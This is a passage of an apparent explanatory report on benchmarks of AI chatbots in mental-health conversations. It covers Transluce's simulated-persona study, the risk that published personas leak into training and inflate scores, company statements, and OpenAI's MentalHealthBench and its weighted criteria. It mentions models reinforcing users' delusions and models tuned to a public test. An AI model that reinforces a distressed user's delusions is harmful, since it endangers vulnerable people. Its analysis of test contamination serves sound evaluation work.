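Publishing the personas and rubrics also lets developers train their models on the test. A company could generate thousands of conversations with the 157 simulated users, reward its model for replies that satisfy the rubrics, and report a much better score. The model might have learned to respond better to distressed people in general, or only to these simulated users.

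This problem mostly does not affect the August results, because Transluce released the personas with the study, after the newest tested models had come out. Later scores on the same personas will be harder to interpret, because newer models may have been trained on those personas. This could happen by accident, since developers collect much of their training text from the internet and anyone can download the dataset.

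One way to detect the problem is to write new personas of the same kind. If a later model reinforced delusions in 5% of conversations with the published personas but 25% with new ones of similar difficulty, most of its apparent improvement would come from familiarity with the test. If the two rates were close, the improvement would probably be real, even if the published personas had helped produce it.

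Keeping a test secret helps keep its data out of AI training but makes the test harder to trust. The *AITE FAQ* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a testing program designed to reduce the risk that test data end up in training data. Secrecy is easier to accept there because the first tasks include genomics data and video events and the tester is a public body. Transluce, a nonprofit with financial ties to AI company employees, has more need to disclose how it tests. It could publish each set of personas after using it and write a new set for the next round, though this would cost more and make scores from different years less comparable.

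### How the companies responded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to the study in statements published by Axios, none of which disputed its findings. OpenAI said that the report "shows encouraging progress" by its own models and those of other labs, and that it had more work underway. Anthropic said that such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they could improve. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, said that the company had a long record of helping people find crisis support and was applying the same research-backed approach to its AI tools.

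In their statements, none of the three companies said what it would change about farewell notes or fiction, which were the subject of the study's main criticism of recent models. The statements are also weak evidence that the study is accurate, because the companies had little reason to dispute a report whose main finding was that their products had improved, and all three had worked with Transluce on it. Axios published no response from the other five developers.

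### OpenAI's MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released its own test, MentalHealthBench, on September 23, 2026. It covers everyday stress and relationship problems as well as emergencies. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and made it open for others to use.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the experts came from 22 countries and that the conversations represent four groups of users, including teenagers, adults and caregivers. The Chinese site labels this short news item as AI-generated, so these design details deserve some caution.

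| | Transluce's study | MentalHealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nonprofit evaluator | OpenAI |
| Clinical experts | More than 30 | More than 80 |
| Conversations | More than 50,000, simulated with the tested models | 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages |
| Situations | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania | Non-acute, high-risk and emergency |
| Scoring | 14 behaviors | 5,262 weighted criteria |

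Each conversation has about four criteria on average. The criteria are weighted, so a model's score depends on how important OpenAI and its experts considered each one. In an invented example, a reply is warm (2 points) and gives a crisis line (3 points) but fails to ask whether the user is safe (5 points), so it scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the missing question were worth only 2 points, the same reply would score 71%.

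OpenAI released results for models along with the benchmark. These scores cover ordinary conversations that Transluce's study left out, and they can show whether one version meets OpenAI's standards better than another, but not whether those standards are right. Consulting more experts doesn't solve that problem, because OpenAI chose whom to consult and what to do with their advice. The same was true in October 2025, when OpenAI worked with more than 170 experts but still measured replies against its own "desired behavior." A developer also has an advantage over competitors because it can improve its models on the kinds of conversation in its benchmark before anyone else sees it, even if it never trains on the test itself.

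Outsiders can correct for some of this when a benchmark is open, as they did with HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of general medical conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) presents a mental health subset of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed, with AI judges from more than one company. Researchers could do the same with MentalHealthBench, replacing criteria they disagree with and testing OpenAI's models against its competitors'. They would also need to add their own cases, because OpenAI selected the existing conversations.
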